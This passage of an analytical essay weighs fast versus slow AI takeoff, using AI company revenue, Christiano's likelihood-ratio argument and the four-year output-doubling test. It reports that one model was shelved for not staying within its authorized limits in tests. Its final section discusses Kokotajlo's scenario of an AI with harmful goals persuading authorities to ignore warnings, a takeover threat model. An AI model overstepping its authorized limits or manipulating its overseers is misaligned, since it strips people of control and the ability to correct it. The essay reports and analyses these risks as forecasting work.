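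Even taken at face value, 26% doesn't imply a huge acceleration. By Davidson's formula for partial automation, fully automating 26% of research tasks would make research between 1.35 and about 2.5 times as fast. Claude still needs supervision on the work it leads, so the real effect may be smaller. This fits Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling in the pace of its research, which it reported in September in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document that describes how it tested the model).

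The change in six months is more striking than the level. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although lines of code don't measure quality. When the company compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, its models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. If AI is becoming better at choosing which experiments to run, it could waste fewer of them, which would weaken the computing bottleneck.

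OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed someone to step in.

The median researcher at OpenAI used almost no AI in February, about $150 worth a day in June and about $600 worth a day by late August, according to a chart from the company's report that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

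The technology writer Ramez Naam is not convinced that this is an intelligence explosion. He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading is compatible with the chart, because researchers can spend four times as much on AI without it getting much better at the hardest parts of their work. Spending reflects how useful researchers think AI is, so Naam is right to look at the results.

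### Skills that matter for research and for sales

AI could become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues model this with a narrow capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, and a broad capability, which helps it produce things the wider economy values. The research loop needs only the narrow capability, so it could accelerate while economic output barely changes.

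They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near future than a broad one. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a model scores higher on a test, so AI can practice these tasks more easily than a task like business planning, where it is much harder to check whether a plan was good.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett have argued that people who focus on automated research have the order of events wrong. In a 2025 article, they predicted that most of AI's value would come from broad automation across the economy, not from research and development. They pointed out that researchers do much more than reason about hard problems, so an AI that could do everything their jobs involve could also do many other jobs. Companies would therefore be selling it widely by the time it could fully automate research. If so, revenue should rise before or during a takeoff.

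AI research is also a small market compared with the rest of the economy. The industry may spend several hundred billion dollars a year on it, including chips. Davidson values each 1% of the world's cognitive work at about $500 billion, so replacing every AI researcher would probably save less than automating 1% of that work.

But the wages saved are a poor measure of what automated AI research is worth to a developer. The developer would mainly want better AI, and might pay far more for a lead over its rivals than its researchers earn. Erdil and Barnett's point about skills is stronger. If AI research needs the same broad abilities as other office work, AI that can automate it will have plenty of other customers. But if AI research consists mostly of coding and well-measured experiments, AI could automate it long before it could automate other office work.

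A narrow acceleration isn't enough for a fast takeoff, though. AI that is excellent at raising test scores might never find a way to make models learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations, and so fall short of AGI. The third view therefore requires progress in research to spread to other abilities eventually. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system used to raise test scores could discover a method that lets models learn from very little data while people are using them. Sales would have been a poor guide to AI's abilities until then, and might remain one for some time if the improvement came quickly.

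### What companies keep for themselves

Even when customers want what its AI can do, a developer may reserve computing power for internal work rather than use it to serve them. Anthropic reserves about two-thirds of its computing power this way. If a developer reserved more for research, its models might improve faster while its sales grew more slowly, and revenue would then understate its progress.

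Moving computing from customers to research would be expensive at the moment. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on computing for customers and booked $16.3 billion in revenue, or nearly $7 per dollar spent. If it had moved a tenth of that computing to research, it would have lost about $1.6 billion in sales at the average rate, and its internal computing would have grown by only about 4%. A company would accept such a loss only if it expected the extra research to be extremely valuable, as it might if the loop of AI improving AI were close to sustaining itself.

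Safety concerns can also keep revenue from reflecting what AI can do. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers but may still help OpenAI's researchers. If it is too unreliable to use internally, though, that also slows the research loop.

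The delay between internal use and release seems fairly short so far. If Willison is right about when OpenAI's researchers got GPT-6 Astra, they had it about six weeks before the first customers did. At the rate of tripling every year, software efficiency rises by about 14% in six weeks. But if the loop had sped up until efficiency doubled every two weeks, it would rise eightfold in the same period, and the public would fall much further behind even if companies became no more secretive.

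### Revenue as fuel for the loop

Gradualists can reply that automated AI research needs chips, and that revenue pays for them. If experiments and large training runs are the bottleneck, automated researchers can't make rapid progress with only the computing power their company already has. The company has to earn or raise the money for more, then wait for suppliers to deliver it. Meanwhile, customers would get useful systems, and the takeoff would be visible in company accounts.

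Cunningham and colleagues' fullest model includes economic loops, in which revenue pays for data as well as computing. They add the strength of these loops to that of the research loop, and progress can sustain its own acceleration if the sum exceeds 1. On their rough figures, the research loop has a strength of about 0.6 (9% divided by the 15% threshold), so the economic loops would have to supply more than about 0.4.

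This result is awkward for gradualists because high revenue could help set off an acceleration that research alone couldn't sustain. Still, the economic feedback loops are slower, since companies must sell products and install chips before they benefit, and that part of the acceleration should be visible. Delays in sales or construction would slow it further. In the first three months of 2026, for example, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data center projects in the United States.

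Most of the money AI companies spend still comes from investors rather than customers, which also weakens the link between sales and computing. Before it went public, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for more than seven years of computing at its spending rate in the first half of 2026. The same money would cover its five largest computing contracts for only about 15 months once they are running in full. As its computing bills grow, Anthropic will depend more on customers or on investors who believe the customers will come.

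The gradualist reply is weakest if the chips companies have already installed are enough for AGI, because past sales and investment would then have funded the hardware needed for a takeoff.

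## How much the revenue should change the odds

All three views allow for AI companies that earn over $100 billion a year before AGI, but an observation can be compatible with a theory and still count against it. Suppose Ann is sure that a bus will arrive at exactly 10:00, and Ben thinks it is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 9:00 and 10:00. Ann is certain that no bus will come by 9:40, while Ben gives this only a one-in-three chance. If none has come by then, Ben could still be right, but that observation is three times as probable under Ann's view as under his.

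That factor of three is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If Ann and Ben seemed equally likely to be right at 9:00, the odds at 9:40 are 3 to 1 for Ann, or 75% to 25%.

### Christiano's calculation

In 2023, Christiano applied this reasoning to AI revenue in *paulfchristiano's shortform*, a LessWrong thread. He expected AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth turned explosive in a slow takeoff, and guessed $10 million to $10 trillion for a fast one. The low end represents ten people in a basement, and the high end is just short of what he expected from a slow takeoff.

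He spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million to $10 trillion, so each of the six tenfold increases gets an equal share. In 2023 he guessed that AI revenue was around $1 billion a year, so it had passed two of the six steps without explosive growth. Someone who expected a fast takeoff would have given this a chance of 4/6, and someone who expected a slow one would have been certain of it. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 4/6, or 3/2 in favor of slow takeoff. At $100 billion, revenue has passed four steps, and the ratio is 1 divided by 2/6, or 3.

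For annual revenue of *R* dollars within the range, the general formula is:

**likelihood ratio = 6 / (13 − log₁₀ R)**

The 13 is there because $10 trillion is 10¹³ dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $131 billion a year is 69% of the way through the range and gives a ratio of about 3.2. Disputes about the exact revenue hardly change the ratio. If OpenAI were earning the $70 billion that the press briefly reported in September, instead of $50 billion, it would be 3.3.

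The range matters much more. Christiano offered to raise its upper end to $100 trillion, to be more generous to the other side, which lowers today's ratio to 2.4. A discontinuist could also claim certainty that AI will earn at least $1 trillion before a fast takeoff, and put all the probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Today's revenue would then provide no evidence.

| Annual AI revenue | Range $10 million to $10 trillion | Range $10 million to $100 trillion | Range $1 trillion to $10 trillion |
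|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 |
| $10 billion | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| $100 billion | 3 | 2.3 | 1 |
| $131 billion | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| $3 trillion | 11.5 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Each tenfold increase in revenue multiplies the ratio by more than the one before, because less of the range is left. On Christiano's original range, growth from $10 million to $100 million multiplies the ratio by 1.2, while growth from $100 billion to $1 trillion would double it.

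The effect of a ratio of 3 depends on a person's starting probability. Someone who gives fast takeoff a 90% chance has odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by 3 leaves odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

| Chance of fast takeoff before seeing the revenue | Chance after a factor of 3 |
|---|---|
| 33% (Christiano's own estimate) | 14% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 99% | 97% |

These figures are for someone who hasn't yet taken any AI revenue into account. Anyone who already updated by a factor of 3/2 in 2023 has only a factor of about 2.1 left to apply.

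Christiano also suggested that the cost of AI might be a more robust measure than revenue, which depends on unimportant accounting questions such as whether a sale is within one firm or between two. The four largest spenders plan roughly $730 billion of capital expenditure, which would give a ratio of 5.3, but much of that spending isn't a cost of AI, so the higher ratio adds little.

### Byrnes's objection

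Byrnes, who doesn't regard LLMs as an early form of AGI, replied that the whole procedure was invalid. He thought Christiano was asking how much money a certain kind of ordinary software would make. He argued that the fast takeoff hypothesis has no bearing on that, and that Christiano had invented a prediction for it.

Byrnes compared this to using the law of conservation of energy to predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The law has nothing to do with the half-life, so it would be absurd to claim that it implicitly predicts a probability distribution spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, and then to lose confidence in the law once someone measures the half-life. A physicist would predict the half-life from other knowledge of nuclei, and Byrnes would likewise predict LLM revenue from what the systems can do and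 how big their markets are.

Christiano answered that if LLMs transformed the world first, that would be a slow takeoff. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is therefore also predicting that LLMs won't do this, so some level of revenue must count against their prediction. They might change their odds only as revenue grows from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, if that is the growth they consider unlikely.

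This is a good answer to the analogy, because sufficiently high LLM revenue would contradict a fast takeoff, while no half-life of tritium would violate conservation of energy. But Byrnes is right that the range from $10 million to $10 trillion isn't his prediction, and the ratio of 3.2 depends on that range.

Byrnes then described a view closer to what he really expected, that AI short of AGI might eventually matter about as much as the internet, the automobile or the printing press, and then level off. Christiano accepted this as a coherent view but asked where the plateau was likely to be, and what principle would make an impact of $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible. Byrnes thought the internet's impact was above $10 trillion, which Christiano doubted. After some thought, Byrnes still expected LLMs mainly to assist skilled people rather than replace them, though he said he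 could be totally wrong. He gave no dollar figure for the plateau, so nobody can work out how much today's revenue should count against his view.

### What was obvious in advance

Byrnes also argued that it would have been very unreasonable to predict that AI short of AGI would never earn $1 billion a year. Translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s. The controversial part of the gradualist forecast is the growth to tens of trillions of dollars or more, and reaching $1 billion is little evidence for that.

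Christiano hadn't found it obvious beforehand that a system trained to imitate human text could hold customer support conversations, write marketing copy or help software engineers, so he had to spread his probability over many points where progress might have stopped. Byrnes admitted that he was guessing about what people used to find obvious.

We can account for this objection by raising the bottom of the range. If everyone should have expected at least $1 billion, then 2023 revenue was no evidence, as Byrnes thought, but today's revenue gives a ratio of 2.1. If everyone should have expected at least $60 billion, the ratio is only 1.2. The objection was therefore much stronger in 2023 than it is now. AI revenue has passed the size of the whole industry Byrnes used as his example, and most of it comes from work that AI could not do in the 1990s.

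He had another reason to ignore the revenue. He agreed that everyone who hadn't expected LLMs to become so capable, himself included, had to change their minds. But once he had accounted for what the systems could do, he didn't see what the sales figure added. A billion dollars was tiny compared with an IT industry worth over $1 trillion a year, and he was mostly surprised that the figure was so low.

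Christiano regarded revenue as a reasonable measure of how broad AI's abilities were and how much work it had automated. But Byrnes has a point about double counting. Someone who has already lowered their odds of a fast takeoff because of their experience with the latest coding agents shouldn't also apply the full ratio for revenue.

### Weak and strong cognition

Another commenter in the thread defended Yudkowsky by distinguishing weak cognition, which can be useful but has limited impact, from strong cognition, which scales into full generality. Someone who accepts this distinction would look for signs of strong cognition in an AI's output. Revenue would matter only through a separate and rather uncertain estimate of how much weak cognition could earn.

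The commenter thought this had happened to Yudkowsky. He had become less sure how much money weak cognition could make, about which he had never claimed much certainty, but he was no less sure that the division exists, because nothing he saw in LLM output had contradicted it.

Christiano replied that people who believe in the division have generally been surprised by what LLMs can do, and that it should lose credibility each time revenue grows. He had seen only vague accounts of it and wanted a description of tasks that LLMs can't do. Without one, he said, defenders who were "shameless enough" could dismiss each new achievement as not real cognition, up to the end of days.

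In the same thread, Byrnes more specifically doubted that LLMs could invent useful new concepts, learn them permanently and keep building on them indefinitely without going wrong. Researchers could test this directly. That would be a better test of the division than sales are, because a company could earn a great deal from AI that writes ordinary software but never does what Byrnes describes.

The division therefore weakens the evidence from revenue but doesn't remove it. Someone who believes there is a limit to how much revenue weak cognition can earn should have at least a rough idea of what that limit is. Anyone who would have put it below $100 billion a year has now been wrong once, and needs a reason to trust their next estimate.

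### Two bits of evidence

Christiano also estimated how strongly the evidence supported the claim that scaling up deep learning will soon transform the world. Revenue and investment were growing extremely fast, which he considered almost certain if the claim was true and at most 25% likely if it was false. That gives a likelihood ratio of at least 4. His confidence in the claim had risen from 25% to 50%, which triples the odds.

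The commenter who had defended Yudkowsky didn't really dispute these numbers, but was puzzled that Christiano thought they justified a rebuke. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so a factor of 4 is two bits. Yudkowsky could accept the two bits and reply that fast takeoff was still his leading hypothesis, as it had been before. If his original confidence was too high, that was a fair but separate criticism.

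The arithmetic supports this reply. If the odds fell by a factor of 4, someone who began at 90% would still be at 69%, and someone who began at 99% would still be at about 96%.

Christiano answered that a factor of two is about as much evidence as people usually get when choosing between realistic views of a messy subject. Ten such factors would take someone from 99.9% to 50%, so even a couple every few years are too important to ignore. He pointed out that Yudkowsky himself was endlessly condescending toward people who had given only a 50% chance to a Covid response as inept as the real one. Their mistake was also a single factor of two, compared with being certain of it.

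He accepted that people could still think fast takeoff more likely, but he wanted them to state their view in a way that let others learn from the evidence, and to admit when some of it went against them. This seems fair, and it matters even for people who are nearly certain. Someone who lowers their probability of fast takeoff from 99% to 97% has tripled the chance they give to slow takeoff, and so the chance that plans for a gradual transition will be useful.

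### Timing or speed

One commenter restated Christiano's argument in terms of dates. Yudkowsky thought AGI might have arrived by now and Christiano did not. It hasn't arrived, so the odds should shift from Yudkowsky's view toward Christiano's by a factor of about 3/2. The same reasoning also favors the view that AGI is impossible over Yudkowsky's.

Christiano replied that this was right only if "now" meant the point at which AI has an impact of about $1 billion a year. If it meant 2023, he wasn't sure he and Yudkowsky had ever disagreed much. In 2010 he had put the chance of transformative AI by 2023 at about 5%, and in 2018 he had put it at about 2%.

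How much the revenue should change the odds depends on which meaning is correct. If two people agree about when AGI will probably arrive and how fast AI sales will grow until then, and disagree only about what happens next, they give today's revenue the same probability, so it isn't evidence for either of them. The commenter thought Yudkowsky's view was roughly like this, with sales growing at whatever rate until AGI arrives, perhaps when AI is already a ten-trillion-dollar industry but probably earlier. On this view, weaker systems can do valuable work, but AGI arrives before they have time to transform the world.

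Another reply in the thread went further, arguing that if AI improves at the pace of human research until it reaches AGI and much faster afterwards, nobody can observe the later speed before AGI arrives.

Christiano had allowed for a position like this. Someone might have independent reasons to think AGI is close, and also think that ordinary AI can't grow fast enough to matter much by then. He would argue with such a person about the date of AGI instead.

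For that person, today's revenue may even point toward a fast takeoff. AI sales would have to grow about 76-fold to reach $10 trillion a year. To get there before AGI, they would have to grow 54% a year if AGI is ten years away, or almost ninefold a year if it is two years away. The closer someone thinks AGI is, the more likely they should think it will arrive before AI has transformed the economy. This complicates Christiano's result, because impressive sales can also persuade people that AGI is close. They could then treat the same news as evidence for a slow takeoff on his measure and, because it shortens their timelines, for a fast one.

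In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that slow-takeoff views usually put AI's large impact later, counting from 2021. The 2023 calculation leaves out this difference in timing, since it treats $131 billion as certain to come at some point before a slow takeoff. But judging by his low 2021 guess about coding models, Christiano might have lost heavily on a bet about total AI revenue in 2026, while Yudkowsky had committed himself to much less. A test that included dates would therefore favor gradualists by a factor of less than 3.2, and might not favor them at all.

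The ratio compares only slow takeoff with fast takeoff, so it leaves out the view that AGI is impossible, which the commenter mentioned. Suppose someone gives slow takeoff 40%, fast takeoff 40% and no takeoff 20%, and thinks AI could easily earn today's revenue as an ordinary technology. If the revenue counts against fast takeoff by a factor of 3, the probabilities become about 55% for slow takeoff, 18% for fast takeoff and 27% for no takeoff. Slow takeoff gains the most, but about a third of the probability that fast takeoff loses goes to no takeoff.

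### Evidence that comes only at the end

Christiano anticipated the complaint that his test is one-sided, since rising revenue always counts against fast takeoff and no amount of revenue before the takeoff could count in its favor. He accepted this as just how things are, and gave an example with the same structure as the bus. Alice thinks the world will end at a fixed time, and Bob thinks it will end at some random moment before then. Bob's view inevitably becomes less likely for as long as the world continues.

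The test is still fair, because the rare evidence for fast takeoff would be decisive. Suppose someone started with a 50% estimate for fast takeoff, and today's revenue has lowered it to 24%. On Christiano's range, a fast takeoff that hasn't begun by $131 billion in revenue has a 47% chance of beginning before revenue reaches $1 trillion. This person should therefore give an 11% chance to a takeoff in that interval, which would prove the discontinuists right and raise the estimate to 100%. There is an 89% chance that revenue reaches $1 trillion without one, which would lower the estimate to 14%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 24%, the person's current estimate.

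In practice this is little comfort to someone who expects a discontinuous takeoff. The evidence would arrive too late to use, and until then the argument would seem to be going steadily against them. People would probably make a long series of small updates toward slow takeoff whether takeoff ended up being slow or fast.

### Which fast takeoff loses

In giving his range, Christiano treats fast takeoff as a single hypothesis, but the people who expect one have very different ideas of what will happen first. Some expect it to start with a group as small as ten people in a basement, who would need almost no revenue. Others expect companies to automate their own research, and those companies would need either a lot of revenue or investors who expect it, to pay for computing power.

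Suppose, then, that a takeoff through automated research begins when AI revenue is somewhere between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year, with the starting point again spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Today's revenue is 6% of the way through that range on that scale. The ratio against this kind of takeoff is therefore about 1.06, which gives someone who expected it almost no reason to update.

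Many people who take fast takeoff seriously consider both possibilities. Someone might start at 50% for slow takeoff, 25% for a jump that could come anywhere in Christiano's original range, and 25% for automated research. Today's revenue lowers their total for fast takeoff from 50% to 39%, which cuts the odds by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 3.2. The makeup of that total changes more, with automated research's share rising from half to three-quarters.

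## What the growth rate of AI revenue implies

In Christiano's 2023 calculation, high AI revenue before growth turns explosive is evidence for slow takeoff, but rapidly rising revenue can be evidence for fast takeoff. If AI's output grows fast enough, AI can go from a tiny part of the economy to a large one in less than four years. That would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even without a sudden jump in capability from one system to the next.

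### A two-part economy

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. It argues that AI could develop gradually and still barely affect total output until it was about to transform the world. A comment under the post gives a simple way to calculate when this happens. Let human output stay fixed at 1, and let AI output, *A*, multiply by *g* each year:

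**total output = 1 + A**

Total output starts to double within a year when 1 + *gA* equals 2(1 + *A*), which gives:

**A = 1/(g − 2)**

If *g* is 3, the one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output. With human output set at 1, AI output then rises from 1 to 3 over the year, and the total rises from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1, so the total grew from about 1.01 to 2, just short of a doubling. If *g* is 2 or less, total output never doubles within a year, however large AI output becomes.

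| Yearly growth of AI output (*g*) | AI output when the one-year doubling begins | The same, if human output is $120 trillion | Growth of total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2 | $240 trillion | 2.85-fold | Slow |
| 3-fold | 1 | $120 trillion | 1.98-fold | Fast, by a hair |
| 4-fold | 0.5 | $60 trillion | 1.50-fold | Fast |
| 8-fold | 0.17 | $20 trillion | 1.17-fold | Fast |

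The boundary is about 2.97 if the rest of the economy doesn't grow, and about 3.2 if it grows by 3% a year.

The faster AI grows, the smaller its share of total output is when the one-year doubling begins. If AI grows eightfold a year, that share is a seventh, and only 2% a year earlier. Growth statistics would show very little sign of the doubling beforehand, even though AI had been growing at the same rate all along.

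The dollar column also affects Christiano's likelihood ratio. His original range assumed that a fast takeoff would begin before AI revenue reached $10 trillion a year. In this model, takeoff begins that early only if AI output grows at least 14-fold a year, and at fourfold growth it begins at $60 trillion. The extension to $100 trillion that he offered therefore seems necessary, and the lower ratio of 2.4 is the better one to use.

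### Christiano's revised odds

The commenter is almost certainly Christiano. He calls the essay that proposed the four-year test his own and says he gave fast takeoff a 30% chance when he wrote it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* attributes a similar estimate, one in three, to Christiano.

He had since raised his estimate to 40–50%, but he hadn't moved toward Yudkowsky's view. Almost all of that probability was for worlds close to the boundary of his own test, where output might take slightly too long to double before the explosive year. He had become more confident that progress would be smooth, and his probability for an abrupt leap, which the discussion called "teleportation", had continued to fall, to below 10%.

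Christiano thought AI's economic output was already more than tripling each year when he wrote the comment. He expected takeoff to be slower than the simple model implies because people and AI would produce more together than separately, factories and computers would multiply more slowly than AI workers, and investment growth might already have slowed by the time AI transformed the economy.

Other considerations pointed toward a faster takeoff. Most AI systems might work on improving AI, whereas only a small minority of people do. If half of all AI labor did that research, progress could speed up once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. He also thought that additional AI systems were worth very little at the time but would become worth much more, so AI's economic value could accelerate just before takeoff.

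He concluded that takeoff would probably be fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending on how much AI research counted toward each measure. He imagined alien accountants who valued everything on Earth by its long-term worth. He thought a fast takeoff was fairly unlikely by their measure, presumably because they would value the research well before it led to products.

### Growth at OpenAI and Anthropic

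The table lists yearly growth factors calculated from the two companies' sales. The last column shows the factor by which total output would grow in the model over the four years before its first one-year doubling, if AI output kept growing at the rate in that row. A factor below 2 means a fast takeoff.

| Company and period | Measure | Yearly growth factor | Four-year growth in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
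| OpenAI, 2024 | Run rate, $2 billion to $6 billion | 3 | just under 2 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Run rate, $6 billion to over $20 billion | over 3.3 | under 1.8 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Booked revenue, about $13 billion to an expected $35 billion | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI, 2027 | Company forecast, $35 billion to $105 billion | 3 | just under 2 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Booked revenue, $41 million to $386 million | 9.4 | 1.1 |
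| Anthropic, 2025 | Booked revenue, $386 million to $4.6 billion | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, year to September 2026 | Revenue over the previous 12 months | 13 | 1.1 |
| Both, January to October 2026 | Combined run rate, $30 billion to $131 billion, converted to a yearly rate | 5.9 | 1.3 |

The figure for OpenAI's 2025 revenue comes from IT之家's *比最初预测高 80%！OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Anthropic's latest growth factor comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which gives an increase of about 1,200%, to about 13 times the earlier amount.

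OpenAI's growth has stayed close to the boundary for three years, while Anthropic's has been far above it. The combined figure is the best of these for judging takeoff, because one company can grow by taking customers from the other. They count sales through cloud providers differently, as Mills explains, but this distorts growth rates less than revenue levels as long as each company keeps using the same method.

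If the combined growth of 5.9-fold a year continued, the one-year doubling would begin in about three years, with AI output at roughly $31 trillion. But AI revenue is now about 0.11% of world output. The test's result depends on how fast AI is growing when it is hundreds of times larger, and growth could slow a great deal before then.

Suppose AI output grows sixfold next year, then by factors of 5, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2 in the following years. Starting from $131 billion, it reaches about $3.9 trillion after two years and $236 trillion after six. If human output stays at $120 trillion, total output rises from $124 trillion to $356 trillion over the last four years, without doubling in any single year. Takeoff is then slow by Christiano's test, even though AI output initially grows at twice the boundary rate.

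### Whether growth has begun to slow

Threefold growth in a year is about 32% a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and 47% in the third, according to InCome Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026). If sustained for a year, those rates would multiply revenue by about 29, 35 and 4.7, so even the slowest is well above the threefold boundary.

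Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them, and mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth. Anthropic's run rate partly supports this. It rose from $47 billion in May (Fortune, 2026) to $65 billion at the end of July, but by only about 9% over the next two months. In October it rose by 14%, a pace that would multiply it nearly fivefold in a year.

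OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times, which credits new models, price cuts and a focus on AI agents. Growth then stalled, which Now Finance's *AI丨OpenAI第四季年化收入據報未達標* (2026) links to a lukewarm response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI's forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027 now looks ambitious. If the year starts at a run rate of $50 billion and sales grow at a constant percentage rate, the run rate has to reach about $190 billion by December.

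The combined run rate gives the clearest sign of a slowdown. From January to August, it grew at an annualized rate of 6.5-fold to 8.6-fold, depending on which day in August the $105 billion figure refers to. From then until the end of October, the rate was 2.4-fold to 3.8-fold. Growth has therefore fallen from far above the boundary to near it. But the slower period covers only two or three months, and one successful model could easily change the result.

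Stock analysts expect much slower growth. The research firm Morningstar values Anthropic by assuming its annual revenue will rise nearly sevenfold over five years, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's slide tests Wall Street's lofty bets on future AI profits* (2026). At that rate, about 48% a year, total output in the model never doubles within a year. Morningstar isn't very sure of its valuation, with estimates ranging from $25 to $188 a share in different scenarios.

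### Limits on growth

Customers' limited budgets are one reason to expect slower growth. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Around 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million over the previous twelve months. At the same rate, a customer spending $10 million now would spend $90 million next year and $810 million the year after, which few firms could afford unless AI was replacing much of their other spending.

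Computing power may limit growth sooner. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, to about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the $8.95 billion for the first half leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter, an annual rate of $39 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that the company has committed to spend $70.7 billion over the following twelve months, about 1.8 times the third-quarter rate, with nearly all of it going to computing.

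To triple its revenue with 1.8 times the spending, Anthropic would have to earn about 1.7 times as much from each dollar of computing. It increased revenue per dollar fivefold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, but that figure then fell from $2.08 to about $1.73. Anthropic could also sign more contracts. OpenAI has also acknowledged that computing capacity is a bottleneck, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026).

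Revenue can also grow at a different rate from the work AI does. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data that the price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026. If a company's prices halve while its revenue triples, it is selling six times as much. Open models, which anyone can download, widen the gap between revenue and use. They handled more than half the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending there. Slower revenue growth could therefore reflect cheaper AI rather than slower growth in its use.

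The simple model also treats AI and people as perfect substitutes, so total output is the sum of what each produces. In practice they often complement each other. A programmer with a coding assistant can finish work that neither could do alone. Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that one kind of complementarity, with AI handling short tasks and people handling long ones, would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow. Another commenter thought complementarity was low enough to ignore.

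An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI and people produce an additional 2√*A* by working together:

**total output = 1 + A + 2√A**

With fourfold growth in *A*, total output rises about 2.7-fold over the four years before the first one-year doubling, compared with 1.5-fold in the simple model. The growth factor of *A* that separates slow from fast takeoff rises from about 3 to about 5.6.

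Today's revenue growth isn't directly comparable with that higher boundary, because *A* is what AI could produce without people, while most current revenue comes from customers who use AI alongside their staff. In this example, the joint part only doubles when *A* quadruples. Complementarity therefore makes takeoff slower for any given growth in *A*, but it also means that early revenue could understate that growth.

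### The historical record

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) describes Kokotajlo's search for past cases that would fail the test. It uses estimates of world output, mostly by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. In one apparent case, output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. In the other, it doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC. The records are too sparse to rule out an earlier doubling within 24,000 years, so Kokotajlo extrapolated from the latest growth rate before that period, at which a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

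The closest later case began around 1300. Output doubled over the next 300 years. It had not doubled over the previous 1,200 years, but it had doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so the case passes. Output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so the growth was partly a recovery.

Fast takeoffs by this test are therefore very rare if every doubling counts as a chance for one, but they look less rare if only major changes in how people produce things count. Of the two obvious examples, the spread of farming apparently failed the test and the Industrial Revolution passed it.

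The Industrial Revolution is also a reason not to take the two-part model literally. In that model, any new sector growing steadily beside a stagnant economy fails the test for some choice of period. For example, if the sector quadruples every 50 years, total output grows only 1.5-fold in the 200 years before its first 50-year doubling. The real Industrial Revolution didn't follow this pattern, perhaps because older industries were growing too, or because the new machines made existing work more productive.

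### Kokotajlo's case against world output

The four-year test may also measure the wrong thing. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the important event is the point of no return, probably a period rather than a single day, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks there is a good chance this will happen years before world output accelerates, though it could also happen afterward.

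Both events would result from AI's growing abilities, but they may require different abilities and take different amounts of time. To accelerate the whole economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace large numbers of workers, and companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms. One very capable AI might be able to control a political faction even if it cost $1 million a day to run. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI with harmful goals could even win without taking power, by persuading the authorities to ignore the few people warning about it.

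The point of no return could also come early even if no AI pursues its own goals. A company that dismissed the risks might use its AI to win the argument about them, or persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on safety measures. In a cold war, governments might keep the best systems off the market, so AI could become very powerful without adding much to economic output.

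Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up only around 1850. Christiano has described slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and at that speed the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would shrink to between 1.5 and 15 years. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy. The two cases also differ because AI companies at least start out in control of their systems, whereas the conquered peoples had never controlled the ships and guns that defeated them.

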